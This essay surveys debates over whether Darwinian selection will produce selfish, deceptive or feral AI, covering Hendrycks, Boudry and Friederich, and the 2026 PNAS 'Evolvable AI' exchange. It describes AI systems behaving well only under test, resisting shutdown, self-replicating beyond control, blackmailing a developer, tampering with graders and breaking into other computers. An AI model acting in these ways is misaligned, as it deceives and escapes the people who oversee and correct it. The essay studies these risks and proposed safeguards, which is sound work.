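Hendrycks expects variation because armies, companies and private users want different things from AI, and because several different models together often make better predictions than one. Heredity, which he calls retention, requires only that new systems resemble earlier ones. Developers can copy a model, adjust it, or train a new one to imitate it. Even a model trained from scratch usually inherits the design and data of its predecessors. Fitness differs because people use and imitate some systems more than others.

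His example outside AI is the web browser. Microsoft issued the last version of Internet Explorer in 2022, and its replacement, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design spread even to its main rival. Browsers meet all three conditions, but the features that spread included ones users wanted, such as tabs, video and pop-up blockers. Meeting the conditions is therefore not in itself a reason for alarm.

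In lecture slides with the same title as the paper, Hendrycks called the danger "a question of degree" that depends on how intense selection is. He expects strong selection because developers can change AI systems quickly, there will be many kinds, and their owners will compete hard. In one of his examples, commanders in a war believe that giving their AI weapons more autonomy carries a 10% chance of losing control of them, but that refusing means certain defeat. They may take the risk, although nobody on either side wants the weapons out of control. If ten separate decisions each carried that risk, the chance of losing control at least once would be about 65%.

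Hendrycks also argued that competition had already made AI less safe. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. Later programs taught themselves, and language models acquired abilities that their developers had not expected. This is good evidence that developers gave up transparency for performance, but weaker evidence about selfishness in AI systems, because a system that people can't understand does not necessarily work against them.

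### Selfishness without intent

Hendrycks uses "selfishness" to mean behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, because the mothers are then ready to mate sooner. A gene that made lions care for all cubs would leave fewer copies.

He thinks several traits could help AI systems spread in a similar way. A system can appear more useful than it is. It can seek money or influence, which would help it achieve its owner's goals. It can also be hard to switch off. People will more readily remove a system they can easily do without, so of two otherwise similar systems, the one that has become part of their daily work is more likely to survive.

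Hendrycks's definition of selfishness covers much more than deception or resistance to being switched off. An AI that does a job and leaves a person unemployed may count as selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, also counts AIs that help people build more intelligent but less understandable AIs. Hendrycks counts altruism between similar AIs as selfishness too, because it spreads information they share.

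Under a definition this broad, nearly anything that replaces a rival is selfish, including a calculator that replaced a clerk. Showing that selection favours selfishness is then easy, but inferring that it favours lying or seizing power is much harder. Dawkins's selfish genes can build altruistic animals, and Hendrycks makes a similar point in his appendix. An agent might spread its information best by giving resources to its offspring or sacrificing itself for its relatives. The alarming conclusion therefore needs evidence about which traits help AI systems spread.

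### Why altruism might not extend to people

Hendrycks considers whether the processes that produced altruism in animals could also make AI systems kind to humans. Reciprocity, in which animals help those who can help them in return, works only while both sides have something to offer. People rarely cooperate with ravens because they gain little from it, and Hendrycks expects very capable AI systems to gain just as little from cooperating with people.

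Kin selection favours helping a relative when the benefit to the relative, multiplied by how closely the two are related, exceeds what the helper loses. Hendrycks's paper states this inequality backwards, but his conclusion still holds when it is corrected. People and AI systems share no ancestry, so their relatedness is zero and no benefit would be large enough for kin selection to favour helping. He adds that people do not treat cows well, although they are far more closely related to cows than to AI systems.

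Selection between groups can favour cooperation within a group, but Hendrycks thinks that groups made up only of AI systems would outcompete groups that included humans once humans no longer contributed anything. Such selection could also make AI systems hostile to outsiders, as chimpanzees are to neighbouring troops.

Some people hope that more intelligent systems will also be more moral. Hendrycks replies that this depends on three claims: that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for humans, and that AI systems will act on them. If each claim had an independent 70% chance of being true, the chance of all three being true would be about 34%.

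These are good reasons not to expect altruism towards humans to evolve by itself. However, a dog breeder who wants gentle dogs doesn't need reciprocity or kinship, because he can breed from the gentle ones. How much protection people lose therefore depends on whether they still do the selecting.

### Hendrycks on artificial selection

In his appendix, Hendrycks gives several reasons why artificial selection might fail. Tests may miss selfishness in a system that can detect when people are watching. He compares this to Volkswagen's software, which reduced a car's emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road. Even if one developer removes selfish traits, others can build more selfish systems that spread faster. After a system is released, it may be too late to act, because people may already depend on it.

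He also doubts that the distinction between artificial and natural selection is useful here. People who are officially in control often choose whatever keeps them competitive, so he thinks one can easily call nearly all industrial AI development natural selection. He cites Godfrey-Smith, who takes a similar view of selection in biology.

His remedies nevertheless depend on people influencing which systems spread. He suggests training systems to weigh several moral theories, giving them an artificial conscience that blocks harmful actions, and building tools to inspect their inner workings. He also proposes a "Leviathan", in which cooperating AI systems, with human help, restrain any that try to seize power. He wants governments to regulate AI and agree treaties. He recommends giving AI systems no rights for the next several decades, partly because rights would limit people's ability to influence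 which systems survive. Above all, he wants companies and countries to cooperate to remove competitive pressure.

Hendrycks compares these measures to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice may cover the holes in another. If three measures each miss 10% of dangerous systems, and their failures are independent, only one dangerous system in a thousand gets past all three. But if the same trick defeats all three, they protect against it no better than one would.

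### Blind selection and domestication

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich replied to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024). They accepted that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but objected that Hendrycks had changed the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He shows that AI systems undergo natural selection in the minimal sense, in which it doesn't matter who or what selects. His evidence that natural selection produces selfishness, however, comes from lions, cuckoos and parasites, where selection is blind. Boudry and Friederich agree that artificial selection is still selection, but they think the difference between artificial and blind selection is crucial for predicting which traits will spread.

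They used Godfrey-Smith's framework of Darwinian spaces to argue that AI development is far from the clearest cases of natural selection, mainly because people with foresight direct it. Developers also borrow freely from one another and make large changes all at once, whereas living things mostly inherit from a few parents and change gradually.

Boudry and Friederich mainly compare AI systems to domestic animals. A population is domesticated if people control its reproduction, and it becomes feral if it escapes that control. By this test, most cats are only partly domesticated. AI systems were still domesticated when Boudry and Friederich wrote, because developers decided which ones to build, change and release. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself that competed in the wild.

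Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions, yet breeders have made many breeds gentle and obedient by killing aggressive dogs or not letting them breed. People have also bred fighting dogs, so the outcome depends on what the breeders want. Similarly, an army could fully control how AI weapons reproduce and select the most lethal. Boudry and Friederich therefore warn that "domesticated" does not mean safe. Dog breeding refutes the claim that selection always produces selfishness, but it doesn't show that developers will choose harmless systems or manage to produce them.

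In *The Selfish Machine*, a popular account of the paper, Boudry (2025) admits that domestication has changed animals only superficially. After thousands of years of breeding, cattle still have an instinct for self-preservation and struggle when people try to slaughter them. AI systems have no wild ancestors with such an instinct, but language models may pick up some of the same behaviour by imitating text written by people, who do have such ancestors.

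### What the Price equation adds

The Price equation shows how the same conditions can lead to opposite results. Suppose that half the AI agents on the market hide their mistakes from users and half report them, and that copying is perfect. If users think an agent that reports no mistakes makes none, they might make 3 copies of each agent that hides mistakes and 2 of each agent that reports them. The average is 2.5 copies per agent. The covariance between hiding mistakes and the number of copies is (0.5 × 3) − (0.5 × 2.5), or 0.25. Dividing by 2.5 gives 0.10, so the share of agents that hide mistakes rises from 50% to 60%.

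Now suppose that independent testers publish the hidden mistakes, and users copy each honest agent three times and each of the others twice. The covariance becomes −0.25, and the share of agents that hide mistakes falls to 40%. Both markets have variation, heredity and differences in fitness, and competition is equally strong in both. They differ only in whether hiding mistakes makes users more or less likely to copy an agent.

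Developers can also affect the equation's second term, which represents imperfect transmission. Suppose that users again prefer agents that hide mistakes, but developers retrain a quarter of the new copies of these agents to report mistakes. Selection adds 10 percentage points and retraining removes 15, so the share of agents that hide mistakes falls from 50% to 45%. Over many rounds it settles at 25%. If developers retrained more than a third of the copies, agents that hide mistakes would eventually disappear, even though users still preferred them.

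Hendrycks's appendix allows for this. His most precise version of the conditions, taken from Godfrey-Smith, requires that copying not bias the trait in either direction. Developers who correct each new version introduce such a bias. Deciding between the two sides would require measuring how much a trait such as hiding mistakes helps a system spread, and how often developers remove it.

### Markets and unconscious selection

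A developer that tests several versions of a model and rejects the deceptive ones is practising methodical selection. Its customers' choices are closer to unconscious selection, like those of Darwin's pointer owners, who changed the breed without meaning to. Customers want a useful assistant today and seldom think about how their choice will affect the next generation of AI systems.

Unconscious selection spreads the traits people value, along with any others that happen to accompany them. Hendrycks gives the example of flattery. Human judges reward an AI for answers they believe are true, so when they are mistaken, training rewards the AI for agreeing with them. Customers can also select against caution. Boudry mentions complaints that some language models had become so safe that they were boring. He takes this as a sign of how strongly companies were selecting for harmlessness, but the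 complaints also show that customers may want riskier models.

Competition also limits methodical selection. A pigeon fancier can keep an unpopular breed for pleasure, but a company that makes its AI more cautious than customers want may lose them to a rival. Each company therefore controls its own models but not which kinds become common. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, gives up more control, because anyone can copy and alter the model. Such a model may still be domesticated on Boudry and Friederich's definition, since people do the copying, but no single breeder controls it.

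The economist Tyler Cowen complained in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, that Hendrycks had no model of such choices. He pointed out that evolutionary biology and economics are full of models, and asked why Hendrycks hadn't used one. Cowen wanted the model to include two assumptions.

One of Cowen's arguments was that people will, at least at first, copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, as they already preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. He would not want to hire a ruthless research assistant, and he doubted that most people would. Where buyers can recognise ruthlessness and dislike it, the covariance between ruthlessness and copying in the Price equation is negative. The same preference for pleasing systems does not select against flattery, which people often enjoy.

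Cowen also assumed that people could give AI systems the kind of contract that economists describe for cases where an employer cannot watch a worker closely. A worker who doesn't mind risk could pay the employer a fixed fee and keep the profits, and so would have a strong incentive to work well. A worker who dislikes risk would want a safer wage and make less effort. Cowen thought that if AI systems did no useful work, people would stop investing in them. But such contracts work only if the AI system cares about the payment and people can enforce the terms. Hendrycks doubts that people could enforce anything against systems much more capable than themselves.

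Cowen reported that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%, and jokingly tried to persuade him to lower it to 79%. Cowen's criticism of the number is fair, since a verbal argument about the direction of selection can't produce such a precise estimate. Researchers have since built formal models of selection among AI systems.

### Aviation and nuclear power

Boudry and Friederich used aviation and nuclear power to answer the claim that competition makes technology more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer. An airline with a bad safety record can lose customers and face costly lawsuits. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to the company's bankruptcy.

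Critics of nuclear energy predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety. Boudry and Friederich reply that nuclear power now causes very few deaths per unit of energy, even counting past accidents. Boudry attributes the improvement partly to the technology, but mainly to public fear of radiation, which led to rules that he now considers excessive.

Hendrycks had already used aviation as an example of good regulation. He says deaths from commercial flights in the United States fell by 95% over twenty years, and he wants similar rules for AI. Both sides therefore agree that safety can improve under competition. But their examples mainly show what happens when regulators, courts and frightened customers punish dangerous products, and give little support to the idea that competition alone would have improved safety as much.

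A plane crash is also hard to hide, and the airline's own customers are among the victims. But Volkswagen's customers could not see their cars' extra emissions, and most of the people who breathed them had not bought the cars. An AI assistant could resemble the unsafe airline if it loses a customer's money, or the polluting car if it helps its owner deceive other people.

Boudry and Friederich admit that AI may be harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors. Engineers can list the main ways a reactor might fail, such as losing its coolant, but a general-purpose AI could help someone make a biological weapon, help a small group take power, or cause harm in ways nobody has foreseen. They answer that AI's many uses will also lead to many kinds of tests and rules, none of which is likely to favour selfishness. Such variety would make accidental selection for selfishness less likely, but a system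 could still pass every test and have a dangerous trait that none of them covered.

Engineers also understand aircraft much better than they understand the inner workings of modern AI. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders domesticated plants and animals without knowing anything about DNA. But breeders sometimes failed badly. Some potato varieties became poisonous, perhaps because a dormant gene had become active again. The breeders controlled the potatoes' reproduction but didn't know what they were selecting. A powerful AI system with a hidden fault might be much harder to withdraw than a poisonous potato variety, which people can stop planting.

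### Systems that deceive their breeders

Unlike a dog, an advanced AI system might understand what its breeders want. If it also wanted to survive, it could behave well during tests and pursue its own aims afterwards. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish system with this understanding would try to undermine its own domestication. But they think the objection is close to circular, because it assumes a selfish system and so cannot explain where the selfishness came from. To count as Darwinian, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it, and Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect this.

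Hendrycks does offer a possible mechanism. Some systems may be selfish through chance or imperfect training, and people will remove the obvious ones but miss those that hide it. Suppose 900 of 1,000 models are harmless, 90 are openly selfish and 10 are selfish but behave well in tests. If the tests remove 90% of the openly selfish models and no others, 900 harmless, 9 openly selfish and 10 deceptive models remain. The deceptive models have gone from 10% to about 53% of the selfish models, but only from 1% to 1.1% of all models.

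The tests have not removed the deceptive models, but they have given them no advantage over the harmless ones. The deceptive models could still spread further, but only if they had some other advantage, such as an ability to persuade users not to replace them, and if new models inherited both their selfishness and their ability to hide it.

Boudry and Friederich accept that a single deceptive system might cause a catastrophe without any gradual evolution. Some AI researchers argue, for example, that a system with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on, because it can't achieve the goal otherwise. Boudry and Friederich's reply to Hendrycks does not refute that argument, because the argument does not rely on natural selection.

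### Feral AI

Despite their criticism, Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become very dangerous if they evolved without human control. Such systems would be feral if they copied themselves without supervision, as computer viruses do, and competed for computing power and money. If their copies also varied in useful, heritable ways, selection could favour those that best resisted being switched off. Boudry and Friederich cite a scenario by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which an army breeds the ultimate soldier by shutting millions of robots in a walled park. The robots fight for control of a factory, and the winners use it to produce the next generation.

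According to Boudry, writing the paper made Friederich a little less worried that evolution would produce selfish AI, though he still feared other disasters, and made Boudry himself take evolutionary dangers a little more seriously. Boudry returned to the contrast between domesticated and feral AI in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), a response to a paper on evolvable AI in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences.

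Boudry and Friederich also argue that AI systems could escape human control without undergoing blind selection, because very intelligent ones would plan their own improvements. They see this as part of a long trend in which intelligence has been replacing natural selection. Humans and their livestock, for example, now make up more than 96% of the total weight of mammals.

Breeders' foresight made dogs gentle only because the breeders wanted gentle dogs. AI systems that planned their own evolution could choose traits that served their own goals at people's expense. If many such systems made different plans, those whose plans produced more copies would become more common, just as companies with better plans gain customers.

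## The dispute over evolvable AI in 2026

Boudry and Friederich agreed with Hendrycks that AI systems could become very dangerous if they reproduced and competed without human control. In April 2026 the Hungarian biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the Belgian AI researcher Steels argued in *Evolvable AI*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS), that this might happen soon. They call AI systems evolvable if the systems' components, learning rules and the conditions in which people use them can undergo Darwinian evolution.

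They think this threshold may matter more than human-level intelligence, because a system that can evolve towards greater complexity does not have to start out clever. Similarly, *Robot Evolution* had already argued that physical robots that evolve could do serious harm with no more than animal intelligence, especially if many of them cooperated as ants and wasps do.

### Breeders and ecosystems

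In Müller and colleagues' breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce. In their ecosystem scenario, nobody sets a standard, and systems become common if they are good at spreading. The distinction closely matches Boudry and Friederich's contrast between domesticated and feral AI.

Programmers have bred software since the 1960s. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* lists some newer examples from the PNAS paper. Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt vary the instructions given to a language model and keep the versions that lead to better answers. AutoML-Zero began with basic mathematical operations and evolved short programs that rediscovered some central ideas of machine learning.

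The paper's examples of ecosystems are simulations. After parasites appeared in Tierra, Ray's simulated computer, their hosts evolved resistance, other programs evolved to exploit the parasites, and cheats invaded groups of cooperating programs. Another simulation, AVIDA, gave each digital organism its own protected memory and rewarded it for performing logical tasks. Competition between hosts and parasites in AVIDA repeatedly led to more complex abilities. Müller and colleagues conclude that selfish behaviour is the default wherever multiplication, heredity and variation occur together in an ecosystem.

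These simulations show that parasitism can evolve without biology and without anyone intending it. But Ray had designed Tierra's instructions so that altered programs would often still run, whereas ordinary software seldom runs after being altered. In Godfrey-Smith's terms, he had built in smoothness. The default that Müller and colleagues describe therefore applies to systems in which useful variants appear fairly often. Nobody yet knows how often they would appear among AI agents on the internet.

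The Darwin Gödel Machine is the paper's best example of AI moving towards an ecosystem. It keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks one, has a language model produce a changed version, tests the new version on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it does well. Because the agents work on their own code, they also become better at making changes. Boudry objects that humans design the tests, which include fixing bugs and solving coding exercises. He is right that people still do the selecting, so the system belongs in the breeder scenario. But it is still evolvable in the paper's sense, because selection can improve how it produces new variants.

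### Designed and borrowed variation

Bacteria can acquire antibiotic resistance by picking up a gene from a quite different species, rather than through a mutation of their own. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, the biologist Rob Brooks explains that AI systems might do something similar. A language model could work out which abilities it needs in order to spread, then find code that provides them.

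Copying existing code could save a great deal of time. Suppose a program needs a routine of ten instructions, each of which could be any of 32, and the routine is useless until it is complete. Random changes would take about 10^15 attempts to produce it. A system that found the routine in a public library could copy it at once. Developers can also take shortcuts by attaching an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, to an existing model, or by merging the parameters of two models into one. A system could also write what it has learned into the version its successors inherit, in which case Lamarck's theory that acquired traits are inherited would be true of AI.

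Müller and colleagues treat all this as a reason for alarm, because it would make AI evolve much faster than living things. It also makes biology a less reliable guide, because the parasites and cheats they cite evolved through blind variation, whereas the evolution of a system with foresight depends largely on what it is looking for. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models agents that produce several versions of themselves and keep the best. Producing more versions speeds up improvement, but if the agents measure the wrong thing, they also reach the wrong behaviour faster.

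### Simple parasites and imperfect control

Müller and colleagues use the rabies virus to show that an organism can manipulate something far more intelligent than itself. The virus has no brain, but it changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it to spread. Simple things can exploit human weaknesses such as a taste for sugar, and language models already exploit the desire for affection and attention. An organism can also cause a disaster without manipulating anyone. When cyanobacteria began to release oxygen, they made much of the Earth uninhabitable for the microbes already living there.

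These examples show that an AI could be dangerous without being superintelligent, but not that manipulation evolves easily, since the rabies virus evolved over a very long history of infecting mammals.

*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, also argues that because AI systems and people use some of the same resources, a system that copies itself efficiently will sooner or later take what people need to survive. A program that began on one computer and doubled every month would fill a hundred million computers in 27 months. But this calculation assumes that nobody switches the computers off or fixes the weakness that lets the program in, and owners of infected machines have usually done both.

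Attempts to remove such a program could make it harder to remove, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose 100 of a million copies can hide from security software. Each sweep deletes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones, and the survivors multiply a hundredfold between sweeps. Hidden copies make up 0.5% of the survivors after one sweep, 20% after two and 93% after three.

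The institute's announcement generalizes this into a rule that any imperfect control of reproduction selects most strongly for escape. The rule holds only if some variants are better at escaping, their copies inherit the ability, and those that escape multiply. Cattle fences are imperfect, but cattle have not become steadily better at getting out, presumably because those that escape rarely have more calves than the rest.

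Partial control can also work well while there are few copies. If one copy in a million gains the ability to hide, a group of a thousand has only about a 0.1% chance of including such a copy, but a group of ten million will probably include about ten.

Müller and colleagues propose measures against each part of the evolutionary process. To restrict copying, they would require human approval before an AI system deploys itself or runs on computers it has obtained. To control heredity, they would have developers treat adapters and merged models as genetic material, recording where each came from and reviewing it before use. Routine tests would penalise deception so that selection worked against it. The researchers also recommend licences, audits and staged releases. In its announcement, the institute goes further and calls for "absolute and complete" central human control of AI reproduction.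 That would be very hard to achieve for models whose weights are already public, because nobody can recall the copies.

### Whether evolvable AI would be a major transition

The paper's subtitle warns of "a new major transition in evolution". Szathmáry and Maynard Smith introduced this idea in a 1995 book that listed eight such transitions, including the origins of chromosomes, complex cells and human language. According to *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, they defined a transition mainly as a change in how living things store and transmit information. They added that after a transition, things that could once replicate independently can replicate only as parts of a larger unit. For example, the bacteria that became mitochondria can no longer live or reproduce outside the cells that absorbed them.

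Transitions can begin for ordinary reasons. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* gives the example of chromosomes, which may have spread because joined genes replicate together and so have less chance to compete. Chromosomes only later made possible kinds of organism that separate genes could never have built. By analogy, a convenient format for merging AI models might matter much more than its inventors expected.

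Evolvable AI could meet the main definition, since adapters and merged models are new ways of passing on information. It does not yet meet the added condition about replication. Müller and colleagues point to teams of AI agents that work as a unit, but a developer can copy one agent separately from its team, which nobody can do with a mitochondrion. These agents also did not replicate independently before they joined the team, so they had no such ability to lose. Human language, the last transition on the 1995 list, has a similar problem, because people in societies still have children of their own. Critics cited this to argue that the list lacked a single principle.

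Müller and colleagues do not claim that the transition has happened. According to The Brighter Side of News, they think AI has not reached two thresholds, because people still maintain the systems and deployment rules still limit open-ended evolution.

Szathmáry warned in the announcement that evolvable AI might "replace or at least dominate humans", but the definition of a major transition does not imply this. Bacteria still flourish about two billion years after complex cells appeared. Also, the oxygen from cyanobacteria was a catastrophe for many microbes, yet photosynthesis is not on the 1995 list of major transitions. Whether evolvable AI would be a major transition therefore does not determine whether it would be dangerous.

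### How near the danger is

In July 2026, PNAS published a commentary by Boudry with a reply from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. Boudry makes the same case at greater length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. He thinks that AI has been domesticated for its whole history and that the PNAS paper exaggerates how soon this could change, though he expects some systems to go feral eventually, through accident or malice.

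Part of this disagreement is about facts. Müller and colleagues had argued that domestic animals are a misleading comparison, because farmers select for traits such as tastier milk, which do not help a cow escape, while developers select for intelligence, which might help an AI escape. Boudry replies that programmers have been making chess programs stronger for decades without making them harder to control. This shows that skill alone does not produce a wish to escape. But chess programs can only choose moves, so their record is weak evidence about agents that can write software and use the internet.

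The two sides also disagree about deception. The PNAS paper mentions models that keep hidden triggers for bad behaviour despite safety training. Boudry thinks language models mostly continue the story they are given, so a model given a scenario about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would. He adds that laboratories retrain models that appear deceptive, which selects against the trait. However, laboratories can only do this when they notice the deception.

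Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who wrote the PNAS paper, answer in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that the source of the deception does not matter much. A system that can deceive people gains leverage over them, and might use it to obtain the means of copying itself with heritable variation. They cite a magazine report of an AI agent that blackmailed a developer, and experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or broke into other computers to do so.

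The April paper said that known agents could not fully self-replicate, so on this point the authors now see the danger as closer. They acknowledge that the copying they cite did not result from evolution, and exact copies would have no differences for selection to act on.

An incident at OpenAI in 2026 supports part of each side's case. Lo and Zhao (2026) recount in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that during a test of about 1,200 agents, much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 took part in breaking into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. This fits the warning that the people who select AI systems can lose control of the selection. But the agents came from an ordinary developer and had not evolved in the wild, so domesticated systems can do serious damage without any ecosystem.

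### Many breeders, selfishness and deception

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Thousands of hobbyists, firms and criminals can alter models with published weights and pass them on. Müller and colleagues think this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry calls it breeding by many breeders, and points out that medieval farmers also produced crops and dogs without a central plan. He expects the variety of breeders to pull AI in many directions, so that no single selfish type takes over.

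Both descriptions fit what people do with open models. Safety depends on whether any breeder produces a strain that spreads without help. If a thousand groups each had an independent 0.1% chance of releasing one in a given year, the chance of at least one release would be about 63%. Variety among breeders makes it less likely that all AI systems become selfish, but gives a single dangerous strain more opportunities to appear.

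The word "selfish" is also disputed. A platform may select AI systems that keep users hooked, and Müller and colleagues describe this as a way for selfish traits to return after a developer has bred them out. Boudry compares such systems to cigarettes, which tobacco companies made addictive for profit. He argues that the harm in both cases comes from what people want, and that calling the product selfish adds nothing. He is right that the company's motives explain the design, but users are just as hooked either way, so the choice of word affects whom people blame more than how much harm they expect.

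In a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry also limits the word "deception" to false signals that benefit the deceiver, consciously or not. A moth whose wings mimic something else deceives in this sense, because moths with better mimicry leave more offspring. He denies that a language model benefits in this way, since its future copies do not depend on whether it fools anyone.

That denial fits badly with his argument about retraining. As Hendrycks had pointed out, removing the models that people catch leaves those that hide their faults, so success at deceiving does affect what gets copied. The effect may be weak, and Boudry could reply that a few rounds of retraining are nothing like millions of generations of moths, but that would again be a factual claim about how strong selection is.

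### Acting before the facts are settled

In their reply, Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle. They quote the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They argue that because some experts think AI could lead to the collapse of society, the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. This is a stronger demand than the Declaration's, which is limited to cost-effective measures.

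Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm. He argues that fear of nuclear power led countries to burn more fossil fuel, which killed tens of thousands of people through air pollution. During the COVID pandemic, some governments suspended a vaccine because it could cause blood clots, although the disease caused far more of them. Like the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, he allows for a precautionary rule against irreversible catastrophes. But he doubts that machine-learning experts are the best judges of whether a computer system could come to have goals like an animal's.

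This dispute is hard to settle by waiting for more evidence, because testing has limits. Müller and colleagues argue that testers will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, without understanding how they work, and so may miss rare failures. If a system fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks on average, 10,000 tests have about a 90% chance of missing the failure, yet ten million uses would produce about a hundred disasters. Boudry accepts this limit and repeats his point that dog breeders managed without understanding genetics. That comparison is reassuring if the harm from each failure is contained, as with one bad dog, but much less so if a single failure could spread to other computers before anyone noticed.

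Boudry's reassurance about feral AI has a similar weakness. He expects an endless arms race like the one over computer viruses, in which domesticated AIs hunt the feral ones, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But parasites that wiped out their hosts would usually have died with them, so biologists would expect to find few such parasites today. Even if most species survive in the long term, they may still suffer terrible losses.

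The two sides disagree less in practice than they appear to. Boudry supports the most important of the proposed guardrails, a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. They still disagree about how much else to restrict, especially open models, before anyone has seen such an agent evolve.

### When a system becomes a lineage

A ban of this kind needs a test for which systems it covers. In a letter to PNAS, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose that regulators look beyond how capable a model is and also ask, "Can this system become a lineage?" They list five properties to check, and the table below applies these to a computer worm that its author has abandoned and to the Darwin Gödel Machine.

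| Property | Abandoned worm | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Creates copies or new instances by itself | Yes | Yes, within a test environment |
| Passes on lasting features, such as code, memories or tools | Yes | Yes |
| Has a way of producing variants | Hardly any | Yes, a language model rewrites the code |
| Faces selection, for example by tests, markets or efforts to remove it | Yes, by security software | Yes, by tests that people chose |
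| Can reach outside resources, such as browsers, cloud computers or robots | Yes, through networks | Very little |

The worm lacks variation and the Darwin Gödel Machine lacks access to the outside world, and a dangerous lineage would need both. The list is more useful than the words "breeder" and "ecosystem" because it shows what would have to change. Giving the Darwin Gödel Machine a bank account and permission to rent computers would be a much larger step toward one than giving it harder programming problems.

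Rana and Singh's own example is Continual Harness, in which an agent rewrites its instructions, skills and memory during one long run. These changes last and provide a source of variation, but a single agent that improves itself is closer to an animal that learns than to a population that evolves. The agent could start a lineage if it produced copies that kept its changes and then diverged.

On this list, market performance counts as a selection pressure, so nearly every commercial product has that property. The list also omits how accurately useful changes pass from one version to the next and how often changes are useful. A system could therefore have all five properties and still break down through copying errors instead of adapting.

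Rana and Singh also propose firm limits on release. Developers would have to keep records of each system's ancestry, as breeders do, and be able to revoke any variant. No agent could obtain cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, and each would have to pass shutdown tests in unfamiliar conditions. Regulators could check compliance without first agreeing on whether a system was really Darwinian.

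### Humans and AI as one individual

Müller and colleagues mostly treat people and evolving AI as competitors. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg used the same theory of major transitions to argue that people and AI might come to depend on each other so closely that selection would act on the combination.

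Rainey (2026) argues in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* that powerful AI systems might change human evolution without reproducing, by reorganising society and so affecting which people have children. This would not create a new individual, because the combination of people and AI would have no offspring. AI systems that did reproduce might form partnerships with people, as bacteria did with the cells that absorbed them. Such partnerships would require the self-replicating AI that Müller and colleagues want to prevent.

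The remaining possibility is that children inherit AI from their parents. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, an earlier article by Rainey, suggests that this could begin soon if people copied the contents of their AI devices to their children. Suppose half the families in a population have an assistant that helps them raise three children, and the other half have a less helpful one and raise two. If every child inherits a copy of the family's assistant, the more helpful assistant's share rises from 50% to 60% in one generation. If children instead pick an assistant at random from a shop, that share stays at 50%, however much the assistant helps.

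People now get their AI from companies, and a model rarely stays in use for more than a few years, while a human generation lasts about thirty. Rainey's new individual would therefore depend on a custom of inheriting AI that does not yet exist. His theory also does not predict a particular outcome. He points out that an organism's own cells can give rise to a hostile lineage, as in the contagious cancers of Tasmanian devils.

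Even a successful merger of people and AI might not be good for people. Organisms that combine into a new individual typically give up much of their independence, as cells did when they became parts of animals. Biologists can describe that loss, but someone who cares about human freedom might reject it even if the combination flourished.

### AI as descendants

The American economist Robin Hanson is more welcoming towards AI. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, published on Overcoming Bias, he argues that evolved creatures are wary of rivals living at the same time but indulgent towards their descendants, even those unlike themselves. He counts future AIs as descendants because AI systems are inheriting human culture on a large scale. In the general theory of selection, he says, a descendant is any later thing that an earlier thing caused to resemble it.

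Hanson accepts that this definition is very broad. If a kicked pebble knocks others in the same direction, those others are technically descendants, though not very valuable ones. He thinks the descendants most worth indulging share many features with us, need our support, do little harm to our other descendants and are likely to spread widely. In his view, advanced AIs score well on these criteria.

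The biology does not show that a preference is "worth indulging". Selection may explain why parents favour their children, but that does not mean people should favour whatever fits a broader definition of "descendant". One of Hanson's readers made this objection, adding that human instincts and traditions evolved around human children. Hanson's list also contains a value judgement that could count against him, because an AI that drove humans to extinction would have done the greatest possible harm to our other descendants, however much of our culture it preserved.

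### Where values come from

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, draws a reassuring conclusion about today's language models from how animals came to have values. A living thing dies if it stops rebuilding itself, so selection has given animals ways of judging what helps and what harms them. Heylighen calls such a mechanism a "vicarious selector", a term taken from Campbell. For example, an animal that dislikes bitter berries spits out a poisonous one, so its sense of taste eliminates a mistake that natural selection would otherwise eliminate by killing the animal.

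A language model does not maintain itself. Engineers restore it if the power fails, and its goals come from whoever writes the prompt. Heylighen concludes that such models have no drive to preserve themselves or to dominate anyone. His argument is a good reason not to assume that an intelligent system will have an animal's motives. But a model can do harm while pursuing the goal it was given, and Heylighen himself discusses systems that exploit loopholes in how people measure success.

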